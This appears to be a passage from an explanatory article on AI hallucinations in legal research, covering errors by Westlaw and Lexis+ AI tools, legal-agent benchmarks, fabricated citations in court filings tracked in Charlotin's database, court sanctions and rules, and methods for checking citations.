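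Even the right document contains many statements that are not the court's own view. A judge may set out the losing side's argument, quote a lower court's ruling and then reject both. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised people's full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the game. In four of the ten Westlaw errors printed in the study, the tool stated the opposite of the court's decision.

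The tools also made errors about the hierarchy of courts. Westlaw's tool produced an answer stating that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law while citing *Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

A tool can also repeat an overruled rule while citing a case that is still valid. Lexis+ AI described an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022, but cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, whose description of *Casey* was the source of the outdated rule. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and Lexis displayed a positive symbol next to it.

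Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software removed citations that Westlaw had flagged as bad law but left the text that relied on them. If so, the claims most likely to be false would also be the hardest to check.

### Newer products and legal agents

These 2024 results do not measure current products, but the same kind of error has appeared since. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with Westlaw's newer tool, CoCounsel, although the authorities in the brief were real. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. In HalluHard's legal conversations, web search did not lower GPT-5.2's hallucination rate.

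Agents that search and reason in several steps have more opportunities to go wrong. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such agents on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. A language model checked each run, including the intermediate steps, for 27 kinds of error. Nineteen were legal, such as leaving out an exception or citing the wrong paragraph, and eight concerned the process, such as misreading a search result.

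The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general-purpose framework, made at least one error in 89% of runs. This rate is high partly by design, because one minor error was enough to count a run and the closed-ended questions were limited to those that six models had each failed four times. It therefore can't be compared with the 17% and 33% for the research products.

Zhou and colleagues found that, on questions with a fixed answer, 68% of the runs that ended correctly still contained a legal error. A benchmark that grades only the final answer would miss all of these errors. Lawyers need to catch them, because a judge has to be persuaded by the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The test covers only Chinese law, so it doesn't show how well agents handle binding precedent in common-law countries.

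Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In a 2025 comparison by Vals AI, a company that tests models, four AI research tools scored 74% to 78% on legal questions, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The four tools included ChatGPT but not Westlaw or Lexis.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) reports a randomised trial in which 60 law students completed four tasks, with or without GPT-4. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

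A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), compared students using no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, which retrieves legal documents. Both tools improved the quality of the work and made students more productive on most tasks. Students using o1-preview produced somewhat more hallucinations than those working without AI, while those using Vincent AI produced about as many. This is good evidence that retrieval can make a legal tool safer, though some errors remain. Because the participants were students doing set exercises, the trial cannot show how carefully a busy lawyer would check the output.

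### Fabricated citations in court

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six fake decisions generated by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

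The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has collected cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in a database. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, which covers 2025, gives a count of 712. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

People without lawyers account for most of the cases, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. According to a *Guardian* article quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior British prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The citation reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search.

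Quarterly case counts have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions are found. If the quarters refer to decision dates, the counts imply that courts had issued roughly 1,600 decisions by mid-May, when the database listed only 1,455. The yearly total is still rising, and 2026 already accounts for more cases than all earlier years combined.

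### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, such as fake cases, false quotations or misrepresented decisions. It leaves out mere allegations by the other side, apart from a few cases where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It counts each decision once, however many fake citations the filing contained.

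The database therefore misses every error that no court noticed or wrote about. Invented cases are probably overrepresented, because misread cases are harder to spot. Coverage also varies by country. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported a total of 1,600 cases in June, including 1,116 from the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. A separate British tracker, which includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

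Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings people wrote with AI, which nobody knows. The database has about 1,390 decisions from 2026. These would equal 1.4% of AI-assisted filings if people had filed 100,000, or 0.14% if they had filed a million. If courts caught only one faulty filing in ten, both rates would be ten times higher.

To estimate how many filings involve AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 court documents through software that detects AI-generated text, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test cited for this software did not include legal text. Even a reliable figure for AI use would not show how many errors courts had missed.

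Charlotin concludes that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". That is plausible given how many documents courts receive, but the database cannot confirm it.

### How courts respond

Courts have fined lawyers, dismissed claims and removed lawyers from cases. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered them to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Punishment doesn't always stop lawyers from citing made-up cases. Scientific American reports that a lawyer in Alabama promised not to do so again, then did so in the next sentence.

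Other measures aim to prevent errors. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or monitor their use of AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024). Florida changed its court rules to require that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). ComplexDiscovery describes a California bill that would require a lawyer responsible for a filing to personally verify every citation, whether or not AI supplied it.

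A duty to verify is more useful than a duty to disclose, because disclosure doesn't identify which citations are wrong. The appeals court in *Farris* held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer, so the duty covers more than invented cases. Judges can make the same mistakes. R Street Institute reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes.

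### Checks for each error

| Error | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the name and reference number together | Real cases that the database lacks may look invented |
| Real case that does not support the claim | Read the cited passage and the court's conclusion | A reader may mistake a party's argument for the court's view |
| Overruled case | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision | An overruled rule quoted from a case that is still in force |

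The second check takes the most work, and shortcuts can hide the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawsuit in which one side complained of fabricated quotations. The other side's lawyer admitted using AI and filed a corrected brief, which removed the quotation marks but still described the cases wrongly.

AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added false case summaries written by language models. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct. In practice, false alarms would make up a larger share of the warnings, because half of the brief excerpts contained an error, probably far more than in ordinary filings.

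The GPT-5 agent found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. According to the paper's conclusion, misstated cases are the hardest to detect, but the agent missed wrong page numbers more often. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so better access to court records might help more than a better model. Missing records also cause false alarms. Of 132 genuine citations that the free database CourtListener could not match, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

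None of these checks would catch a bad argument based on sound authorities. Hicks cites a test by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily for their client. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these mistakes.
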